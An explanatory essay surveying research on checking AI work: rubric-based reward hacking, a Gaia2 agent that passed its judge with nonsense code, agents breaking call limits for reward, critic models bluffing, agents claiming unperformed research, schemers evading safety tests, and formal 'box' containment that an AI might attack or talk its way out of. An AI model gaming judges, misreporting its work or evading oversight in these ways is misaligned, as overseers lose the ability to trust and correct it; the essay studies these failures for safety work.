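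A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer and gives each one a number of points. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the points earned divided by the total available. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 2 for not suggesting a drug dose. An answer that advises calling an ambulance and doesn't suggest a drug dose, but doesn't ask how long the pain has lasted, gets 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7.

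Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models applied the same rubrics to the answers, but its verdicts played no part in the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

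| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of what the model was newly rewarded for was therefore wrong in the panel's view. This model scored highest on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, although its training reward had kept rising.

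The judges often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. They also credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted answers that mentioned the right topic without making the precise point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

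The rubrics are a likely explanation, since about 90 per cent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9 per cent depended on its being correct or leaving something out. The model learned to write longer answers that made more claims, including more false ones. This specification gap is hard to avoid because people can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it can mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that they showed a correlation, not a cause, and that they trained each version only once. Their panel also consists of AI models, which may miss some of the same errors as the judges.

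The researchers found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely tracked the panel's scores, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

Others have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed list. If the rubric has no penalty for false claims, though, this doesn't add one. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, which let them identify when a model began to exploit those biases. They also tested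 an AI agent that searches the training logs for that moment.

### How an agent got nonsense past its judge

A program can check parts of some tasks and leave only the rest to a judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. For each task, people listed the smallest set of changes that would complete it. A program compares the agent's changes with this list and requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to. For flexible details such as the wording of the reply, a model judge compares the agent's version with the correct one.

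On 450 runs that people had labelled, this combination gave the right verdict 98 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a model that judged everything itself. When the combination accepted a run as a success, it was right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the model alone.

The researchers then used an early version of the combined verifier as the reward in training. When a task only requires looking something up, the only change to check is the agent's final message to the user, so the reward depended heavily on the judge. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code. In one example, a user asked which contact appeared most often in their calendar, and the agent replied with convoluted template commands that contained no name. The judge had the correct answer to compare against but still accepted the message.

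Froger and colleagues fixed this by having the judge also check the style of each message, using the same check for every task. This prevented further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments. The problem was easy to fix because anyone who read the messages could see they were nonsense. A false but well-written answer would pass a style check, and in much of the work that no program can grade, the judge has no correct answer to compare it with.

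Gaia2 can grade an agent's changes because its tasks state the user's wishes with little ambiguity. Some tasks are deliberately ambiguous, but the guidelines require those requests to include an instruction to report any ambiguity. The user who asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" gave no such instruction.

### Policies that a program can apply

Some organisations write their rules as programs, for example to control who may use a cloud service. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses such policies to grade the reasons a model gives for a decision, a task developers would normally leave to a judge. The policies were already programs, so the study doesn't show how to turn a staff handbook into one.

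Each of the main policies allows or blocks a request based on ten facts, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These facts have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which facts determined each decision. For example, if a policy blocks a request only when it sends customer data to an outside address, the type of data and the destination fully explain every block.

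The exact reward combines precision P, the share of the cited facts that mattered, with recall R, the share of the necessary facts that the explanation cites:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An explanation that cites only the two facts scores 1. One that cites all ten has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. The full reward also penalises overlong explanations and wrong decisions.

The researchers trained a small model with this exact reward and with seven degraded versions of the checker, each with one flaw. They also recorded the exact score in every run. Before this training, the model scored 0.731 on policies it had not seen.

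| Checker used in training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84 and 0.91 (two runs) |
| Checks only that the cited facts are enough to settle the decision | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Measures only recall | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.71 |
| Misreads whether each fact was cited, at random, 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| The same, 15% of the time | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| The same, 30% of the time | 0.64 |
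| Can't tell some related facts apart | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| Has a model judge work out which facts were cited | 0.87 |

A checker that tests only whether the cited facts are enough can't detect padding, because adding facts never makes them insufficient. The models trained with it cited about eight facts where three might have settled the decision. In the first of the two runs, the checker gave the held-out explanations an average score of 0.94, while the exact score was 0.67.

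The checker that looked only at the decision failed in a different way, because the model almost always got the decision right. The attempts in a group usually all got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

The missing rule did little harm in training because the checker still ranked most explanations correctly, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking within a group. The same checker could be dangerous if a company used it to approve requests, because removing one important rule from a policy changed 10 per cent of the policy's decisions.

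Before training, the researchers had measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The checker that looked only at the decision did so about half the time, no better than chance, and the one that ignored padding did so 21 per cent of the time. This error rate, whether the checker tended to score too high or too low, and how often it gave a whole group the same reward together predicted what kind of failure each run would show. Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers who can't avoid errors to prefer a checker that is too strict.

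The size of the damage is much less certain. When they repeated the experiment with other software and settings, the checker that ignored padding did harm in all ten runs, but the harm was only 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with about 0.22 originally. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. No model they trained had more than about 4 billion parameters.

### Splitting the work, debate and critique

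Bowkis and colleagues describe another option, which is to split a hard-to-supervise task into subtasks that are easier to supervise. For example, an agent's advice on moving a company's database could be divided into a price comparison, a trial recovery from a backup, and a list of the programs that use the database. Someone can check the first two fairly well. The list is harder to check because that means looking for programs missing from it.

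Someone also has to judge whether the parts together give the right advice. A rubric similarly splits quality into parts, and in the rubric experiment, the medical model met more of the separate criteria after training but gave worse answers overall.

In debate, two models defend opposite answers before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that false claims would be easier to expose than to defend. They tested it on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when the pixels were chosen at random.

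That experiment used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether debate helped. When nobody knows the answer, they can't be sure the more truthful debater is winning. Debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge, so if the judge had a weakness like the one in Gaia2, both would learn to exploit it.

Critique has a similar difficulty. An input that makes a program fail can confirm a critic's verdict that the program is buggy, but no test can confirm the verdict that it is correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when the critic is rewarded for either verdict anyway. The critic gets a reward of b for answering "correct", which nobody checks, and r for answering "buggy" with an input that makes the program fail.

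On a buggy program, the critic can bluff by answering "correct" and collect b every time. If it looks for a failing input instead and succeeds with probability p, it earns p × r on average. Honesty should therefore survive training when

p × r / b > 1.

Before training, one of the code models found a working input 73.5 per cent of the time. If the rewards r and b were equal, the ratio would be 0.735 and bluffing would earn more. Raising r to 1.5 times b brings the ratio to 1.10, so bluffing would earn less.

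The rule held up well in seven sets of experiments on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. In some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, the model also stayed honest, because it got better at supplying evidence before it stopped trying to. In one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still recover the truth from the model's internal activations after the model had started bluffing, so the bluffs did not come from ignorance.

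Simply making the reward for bugs much larger doesn't work either. At a reward ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct, and called most of the rest buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward for confirmed bugs and reducing it once the critic has improved. In one set of puzzles, models trained this way gave the honest verdict at least 67 per cent of the time. Models given the lower reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 per cent, and recovered to at most 47 per cent by the end.

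### Profit, uptime and other later outcomes

A company could also reward an agent for results it cares about directly, such as profit or uptime (the share of time a service is running). Nobody has to write a rubric, and no judge can be fooled by a well-written report. But results arrive late and depend on many things besides the agent's work. For example, an approaching holiday may raise sales just after an agent changes the website. An agent rewarded for uptime might also put off security updates that require a restart.

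Even a reward that measures useful work accurately can teach an agent to break rules. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, gave agents computing jobs that they could speed up by calling an outside service. The instructions limited the number of calls, but nothing stopped an agent from making more. It was always possible to do the required job within the limit, though some ways of breaking it earned more than any honest attempt could. Shen trained one model with a reward for work alone, and another with the same reward minus a fixed penalty for any violation along the way:

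| | Before training | Rewarded for work | Also penalised for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done under the strict limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Attempts that broke a rule under the strict limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done with a larger allowance (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Someone who looked only at the work would have preferred the model that broke the rules in three out of four attempts. The bottom row shows that this model was more capable, but some of its extra output under the strict limit came from calls it wasn't allowed to make.

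A model can learn to break rules even when most of its training tasks don't reward it for doing so. In another run, only a quarter of the tasks rewarded rule-breaking, but after 128 updates the model broke the rules profitably in 97.9 per cent of attempts on the restricted version of this task.

Honesty is the best strategy only if the penalty for cheating is larger than the most an agent can gain by it. If the best attempt that breaks a rule scores 0.9 and the best honest one scores 0.7, any penalty above 0.2 is enough. A program must also detect every violation, which is harder. A program can easily count calls to a service, but none can reliably detect that an agent deleted a branch a colleague was relying on.

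### Does skill carry over from mathematics and code?

Developers could avoid all these substitutes if training on gradable work also made models better at everything else. Yin and colleagues tested this by training the same small model on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the kind of reward:

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
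| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, graded by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics helped a lot with open-ended requests, but training on chat helped about twice as much and improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training on a larger set of gradable questions from many subjects didn't close the gap. The scores for open-ended requests come from a model judge, which may share some of the reward model's biases. Longer answers and neater formatting don't explain the whole difference, because a clear gap remained on another benchmark that corrects for both.

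*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results from a comparison of 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 percentage points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on questions about law, medicine, finance and similar subjects. When the researchers ran the training themselves, on mathematics or code alone, performance on these other subjects fell.

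The two studies started from different kinds of model, which may explain much of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues mostly used a model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so almost any training might have improved its answers to ordinary requests. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose models that could already follow instructions. The law and medicine questions Hu and colleagues used also had set answers, so their results show how well skill carries over to less structured work, but not how well it carries over to work that nobody can grade.

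Models may carry over working habits, rather than knowledge, from tasks a program can grade to tasks it can't. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks, and its scores on six other benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20 points. They concluded that the model had mostly learned "a way of finishing work". This habit could be useful in work that no program can grade, although the evidence comes from benchmarks of agents' work, not from such work.

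Progress on hard-to-check work is also easy to miss. A researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce the debate experiment with handwritten digits. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so pass-or-fail grading made the ability seem to appear suddenly. But the researcher also listed 14 requirements for a correct version, and the number that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some of the later failures resulted from small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two debaters cooperate.

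A pass-or-fail reward would have taught the early models almost nothing, whereas counting the requirements an attempt meets separates a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Reproducing an experiment is only one task, and much of it is programming, so progress on less technical work may look different. A model trained on a list of requirements, which is a kind of rubric, could also learn to meet the list without reproducing the experiment.

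### Does good conduct carry over?

Bad conduct can spread from gradable tasks to other work. Jose and Stastny found that models that learned to cheat on tests then misbehaved elsewhere, but models trained on repaired tests didn't get worse. The danger therefore seems to come from rewarding misconduct, not from using a program to grade. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) likewise reports that training with verifiable rewards improved models' reasoning without weakening their safety.

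Good conduct can also carry over to new kinds of task. Shen gave the model that had learned to respect limits on resources 32 new tasks about releasing finished work. The rules changed partway through, so an earlier test report or approval might no longer count. The model finished without breaking a rule in 89.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 53.1 per cent for a model rewarded only for completing the work. Both models did all the work, so checking only the finished product would not have shown the difference.

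The effect was weaker in the other direction. When models trained only on repairing software and reporting the results honestly had to share out limited resources, profitable violations fell from 45.2 per cent of attempts to 27.4 per cent with the penalty.

In all these tests, the instructions stated the rules and a program could detect every violation. The tests show that a model can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar rules, but not that it will respect a colleague's unstated wishes. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem for honesty. If developers can't reliably measure honesty on hard tasks, they can't tell whether training on easier ones has worked.

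## Where does alignment effort matter most?

A checker evaluates a piece of work, not the system that produced it. Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof even if the model that wrote it would sabotage its developers given the chance. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, therefore matters more where the check doesn't cover everything people need to know.

A proof checker's verdict is enough to accept a theorem once somebody has read the formal statement and its definitions, although it doesn't cover what the model did while searching for the proof. By contrast, when an agent has access to live systems, its actions take effect immediately. No checker can tell whether a colleague still needs the branch the agent is about to delete, so a company that lets it act is relying on the agent's judgement.

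The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and whether they had reason to be careful. People often have good evidence that a human colleague is making an honest effort, but with an AI they have to get that evidence by studying how the system behaves in other situations or what happens inside it. The weaker the check on the output, the more people have to rely on evidence about the process.

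### Alignment research that only looks right

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are most worried about fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, above all alignment research. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people find out whether the next is safe. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the assessment is good enough, developers release the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

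Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming. They still expect the plan could fail, for these reasons:

1. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI the power to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal.
2. That judgement is a fuzzy task, and people are unreliable at it. (Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy too, but people do it well.)
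3. Agents trained on people's approval learn to produce whatever people approve of, including mistakes that people overlook.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the mistake may be the release of a dangerous system.

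The research could produce a convincing assessment that is wrong, which would be worse than finding no solution, because people would at least know they hadn't found one.

Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research. One reason is that training selects for mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose that 50 of 100 papers contain a serious mistake. In 40 of them it is a statistical slip, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and in the other 10 it is a bad assumption, which they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers catch 37 of the 50 mistakes. If training on their verdicts then removes all but four of the slips and none of the bad assumptions, 14 mistakes remain, and reviewers will catch about five. The papers have improved, but reviewers now miss most of the remaining mistakes and find so few that the research looks almost clean.

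Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as `scheming_test.py`, where the model being tested can read it.

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong assessment if they share an assumption. Suppose that, before any research, an agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and that ten papers each report a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose that all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the theory is wrong, and a scheming agent would then pass every test, the probability of scheming after ten passes is about 9 per cent. It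 would still be about 9 per cent after the agent passed a hundred more tests based on the same theory.

In practice, nobody has a list of the shared assumptions. Agents with the same weights and training may share blind spots, and so may the people who review their work. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, and his coauthors on the paper doubt that debate in its present form solves this problem. Debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, and a judge can check a single step. But a safety assessment has to combine many probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods have no good way to do this.

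There is already plenty of evidence that agents oversell their research. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports on nine agents that each wrote 15 papers following up work by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. But people found these faults, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It is still a prediction that agents will make errors that survive careful review.

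Researchers could test methods of oversight by having one team hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another looks for them with AI assistance. They could also have non-experts supervise work whose quality an expert can judge, and measure how much each method helps.

### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the same institute's alignment team, compares alignment with capabilities research (making AI more capable). It describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. For example, testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effect on patients, while giving it to patients is informative but may kill them.

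Someone training an AI to make money can move along this trade-off gradually, rewarding it first for gains in a simulated trading account, then for gains in a real one, and finally for raising a company's value. Each step risks more, but a company can survive several failures and learn from them. How well the AI answers fuzzy questions, such as whether a research idea is good, eventually affects a measurable number.

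Alignment may have no such sequence of steps. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and try again, and the safe alternative, rewarding research that looks good to human reviewers, has the faults that Bowkis and colleagues describe. If so, automated capabilities research could advance faster than automated alignment research even if alignment is solvable. The note traces the dispute to two factual questions: how much researchers can learn about superhuman models from experiments on today's, and whether models will improve gradually or in jumps. If they improve gradually, researchers can study each generation as a fairly close and less dangerous stand-in for the next.

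Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks a lot of alignment research resembles normal science. He divides research into three kinds. In the first, researchers only have to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. In normal science, they have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, and people have a poor record of settling disputes that way.

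He proposes automating the experimental part of alignment research first. Agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, how models generalise, and ways to detect scheming. The results would help people supervise the conceptual part. Biology and other sciences have similar problems with evaluation, so companies also have commercial reasons to work on them.

The two views overlap, because Carlsmith accepts that combining diverse evidence into a safety case, the task that worries Bowkis and colleagues most, is partly conceptual work. He thinks people may be able to do it without much conceptual help from AI for the first systems that match top human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues answer that even routine experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for, and that mistakes in these affect the final assessment. Carlsmith's order of work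 still seems sensible, since better experiments help in either case, but researchers would still need a reliable way to combine the results.

### Could checkers cover the whole world?

Another response is to make more of what AI systems do checkable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

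They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 per cent a decade. They argue that testing alone can't give similar confidence in an AI, because the conditions of use will change and a deceptive system might recognise the test.

The world model is necessary because people care about outcomes. To verify that deleting a branch didn't destroy work that someone needed, a program would have to represent who uses the branch and what they plan to do.

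Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model. If an agent provably keeps to its specification within the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then the agent keeps to the specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If an agent takes 1,000 actions on a company's servers, and each has at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all of them succeed could be as low as 37 per cent. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 raises that chance to at least 99 per cent.

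Engineers can estimate such errors for an aircraft controller, but nobody knows how often a model of a company's staff would be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could list everything people might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the agent would have to be safe in every case. This avoids false confidence, but it can rule out useful work. If the list includes any colleague returning to any old branch, the agent can never delete one.

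Critics object that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but people might be unable to read or audit the AI's model. They also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a better reply, though some safeguards, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, need hardly any assumptions.

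After reviewing 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic and points to research in which systems learned world models with a measurable error. That measurement could supply the ε in the formula, but only for conditions like those of the measurement.

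The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice has moved towards software. Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. According to an interview from ARIA (2025), the programme stopped the selection process for one of its technical areas and widened its planned toolkit from controlling physical systems to mathematical assurance more generally, including software and hardware verification. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA attributes the change to rapid AI progress and names cybersecurity as the main application. The revised plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, describes tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work. The change puts the effort where specifications are easier to write, though it doesn't show that broad world models are impossible.

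*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* also starts from software. It proposes using formal methods to audit the work of AI systems that may be misaligned. The guarantee would come from "the box, not the monster you put in it", so it wouldn't depend on understanding the model. The paper lists several weaknesses of this approach. Code can meet every stated requirement and still be dangerous in a way that nobody specified, the AI may attack the verifier, and a system that can't break out of the box may persuade a person to let it out. Lean's soundness bugs show that attacks on the verifier are a real danger.

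The author thinks better tools for writing specifications are the most urgent need, because most of the other problems depend on them. A reader replied that such tools would only move the difficulty to determining whether the specification fits the world, and the author agreed.

### Reading the question instead of the answer

If specifications still depend on human judgement, perhaps human effort should go into them. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, wants people to check the question and leave the answer to the verifier. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to audit, but the theorem's statement is short. Miranda warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, presumably because people will rely on it.

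Machine checking works well in mathematics, and Miranda sees no reason in principle why feelings, values and relationships couldn't be described formally too. Even if Miranda is right, somebody would have to find the formal description and recognise it as correct.

Outside mathematics, a short specification may also leave most of the difficulty unstated. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who follows it, so defining "harmful" requires a detailed world model. They rank specifications by how much safety each would provide, from no specification to a complete account of what people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as a robot not hitting anything, rank near the middle, and engineers already write these routinely.

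A limited rule, such as a requirement to stay out of one database, is either met or not. That is an advantage over a reward for profit, which always gives an AI a reason to seek more. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that training creates no incentive to go beyond them.

Auditing a specification is itself a fuzzy task, and few people can do it well for a subject like that of Connes's conjecture. As AI systems write more of the specifications, reviewers may approve statements that only look right, the same danger Bowkis and colleagues describe for research papers. Work on specifications therefore depends on progress in supervising fuzzy tasks, though there is usually much less to review.

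An organisation can also change the job so that it needs less judgement. If every branch has a registered owner and an expiry date, and everyone knows that the company deletes expired branches, a program can check most deletions. Somebody still has to make colleagues keep the register up to date.

### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put that organisational work first. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what the technology can do. They want a wide range of defences against its risks, including alignment, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from failures, whatever their cause.

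In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to study how regulators could make trials faster and more efficient, rather than assume that AI will remove such obstacles or that they should be left in place. Two of them had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people should think of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, rather than as a separate species.

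They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which all three helped to write. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of an unpublished AI paper, six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

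The researchers did this with two papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but human reviewers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also asked other AI systems for reviews. Those systems pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

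Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low.

Other results make the dividing line less clear. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a paper they had never seen. Success had a numerical score, yet the best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the original method's gains when adjusted for speed. Fable 5 repeated nearly identical runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which made a useless method look better. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in one area. By contrast, *Open-World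 Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's store with one avoidable human intervention.

So agents can fail at work that a program can score, and they can succeed at fairly messy work. A project's length and its need for new ideas may matter as much as whether a program can grade the result. None of these studies shows that the gap is growing, which would take repeated measurements on comparable tasks. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their task than models would have a year earlier. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their own tests regularly.

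The case for resilience doesn't depend on that gap. At PocketOS, a separate backup would have made the deletion reversible whether the agent was careless, confused or malicious. But a backup helps only if someone survives the failure and can still use it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that the essay understates how much superintelligent AI could change. Resilience is a good answer to accidents society can recover from but a much weaker one to a system that could prevent recovery.

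### When output outruns checking

Companies may not use the safeguards they have. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls quickly while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time and experience. They sort work by these two costs:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
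|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The runaway risk zone is the dangerous one, because companies can profit from work that nobody has checked. Suppose an agent's change to a live system earns a company $100 and a full check costs $60. One unchecked change in a hundred causes $10,000 of damage, of which the company bears $1,000 and its customers bear the rest. The company expects to make $90 from an unchecked change and $40 from a checked one, so it skips the check. If customers' losses are included, the unchecked change is worth nothing on average. Catalini and colleagues call such hidden costs to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, and want liability rules that make companies pay for them.

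Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a company that automates their jobs may have fewer experts later. Meanwhile, experts help train their own replacements by turning what they know into data. As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests fewer people are entering these jobs, but it doesn't yet show a shortage of competent reviewers.

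They say that using AI to check AI produces false confidence, because two systems with similar training may miss the same errors. This problem of correlated evidence affects ordinary business as well as alignment research. Anthropic's classifier is a partial counterexample, since it caught many more of the clearly dangerous commands than the human testers did, but an AI checker that is far better than a tired person can still miss the same errors as the agent it supervises.

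The model assumes that human biology limits checking, which is too pessimistic for proofs, where a program does nearly all the checking. The gap between output and checking should therefore widen much faster in some kinds of work than in others. Catalini and colleagues recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into something an expert can review, simulated practice to train new experts, and systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight fails. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, quotes Catalini comparing unverified work to technical debt that will "come due" at some point.

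### Which disagreements are about facts?

Several of these disputes turn on factual questions, and researchers could make progress on them with experiments:

| Question | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Do reviewers miss more mistakes in AI research than in human research? | Have experts and agents write comparable papers on questions with known answers, and count the mistakes that survive review |
| Do lessons from today's models hold for more capable ones? | Predict how each new model will behave before testing it |
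| Can a world model support useful guarantees for office work? | Compare its predictions with what happens in one company |
| Is AI falling behind on open-ended work? | Give successive models comparable open-ended projects |

The second test is limited because a prediction may hold for ten generations of models and then fail for the first one that could take power. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about that case.

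Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Two people may agree that an irreversible catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening and that many smaller accidents are almost certain, and still differ about which to work on first. They may also differ about how much useful work to give up for safety, for example by accepting an agent that always asks before deleting a branch. Different people can act on different positions at the same time. An expert in Lean can improve specifications while a hospital tests its backups.

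Where effort matters most also depends on who else will pay for the work. Companies have commercial reasons to improve checkers for code and to stop agents from deleting company databases. They have less reason to prevent losses that fall on others, which is an argument for liability rules. A company that wants to release a new model also has little to gain from discovering that its safety assessment is overconfident. Researchers and funders outside the companies can therefore add most by testing how well people judge automated alignment research, before anyone has to rely on it.
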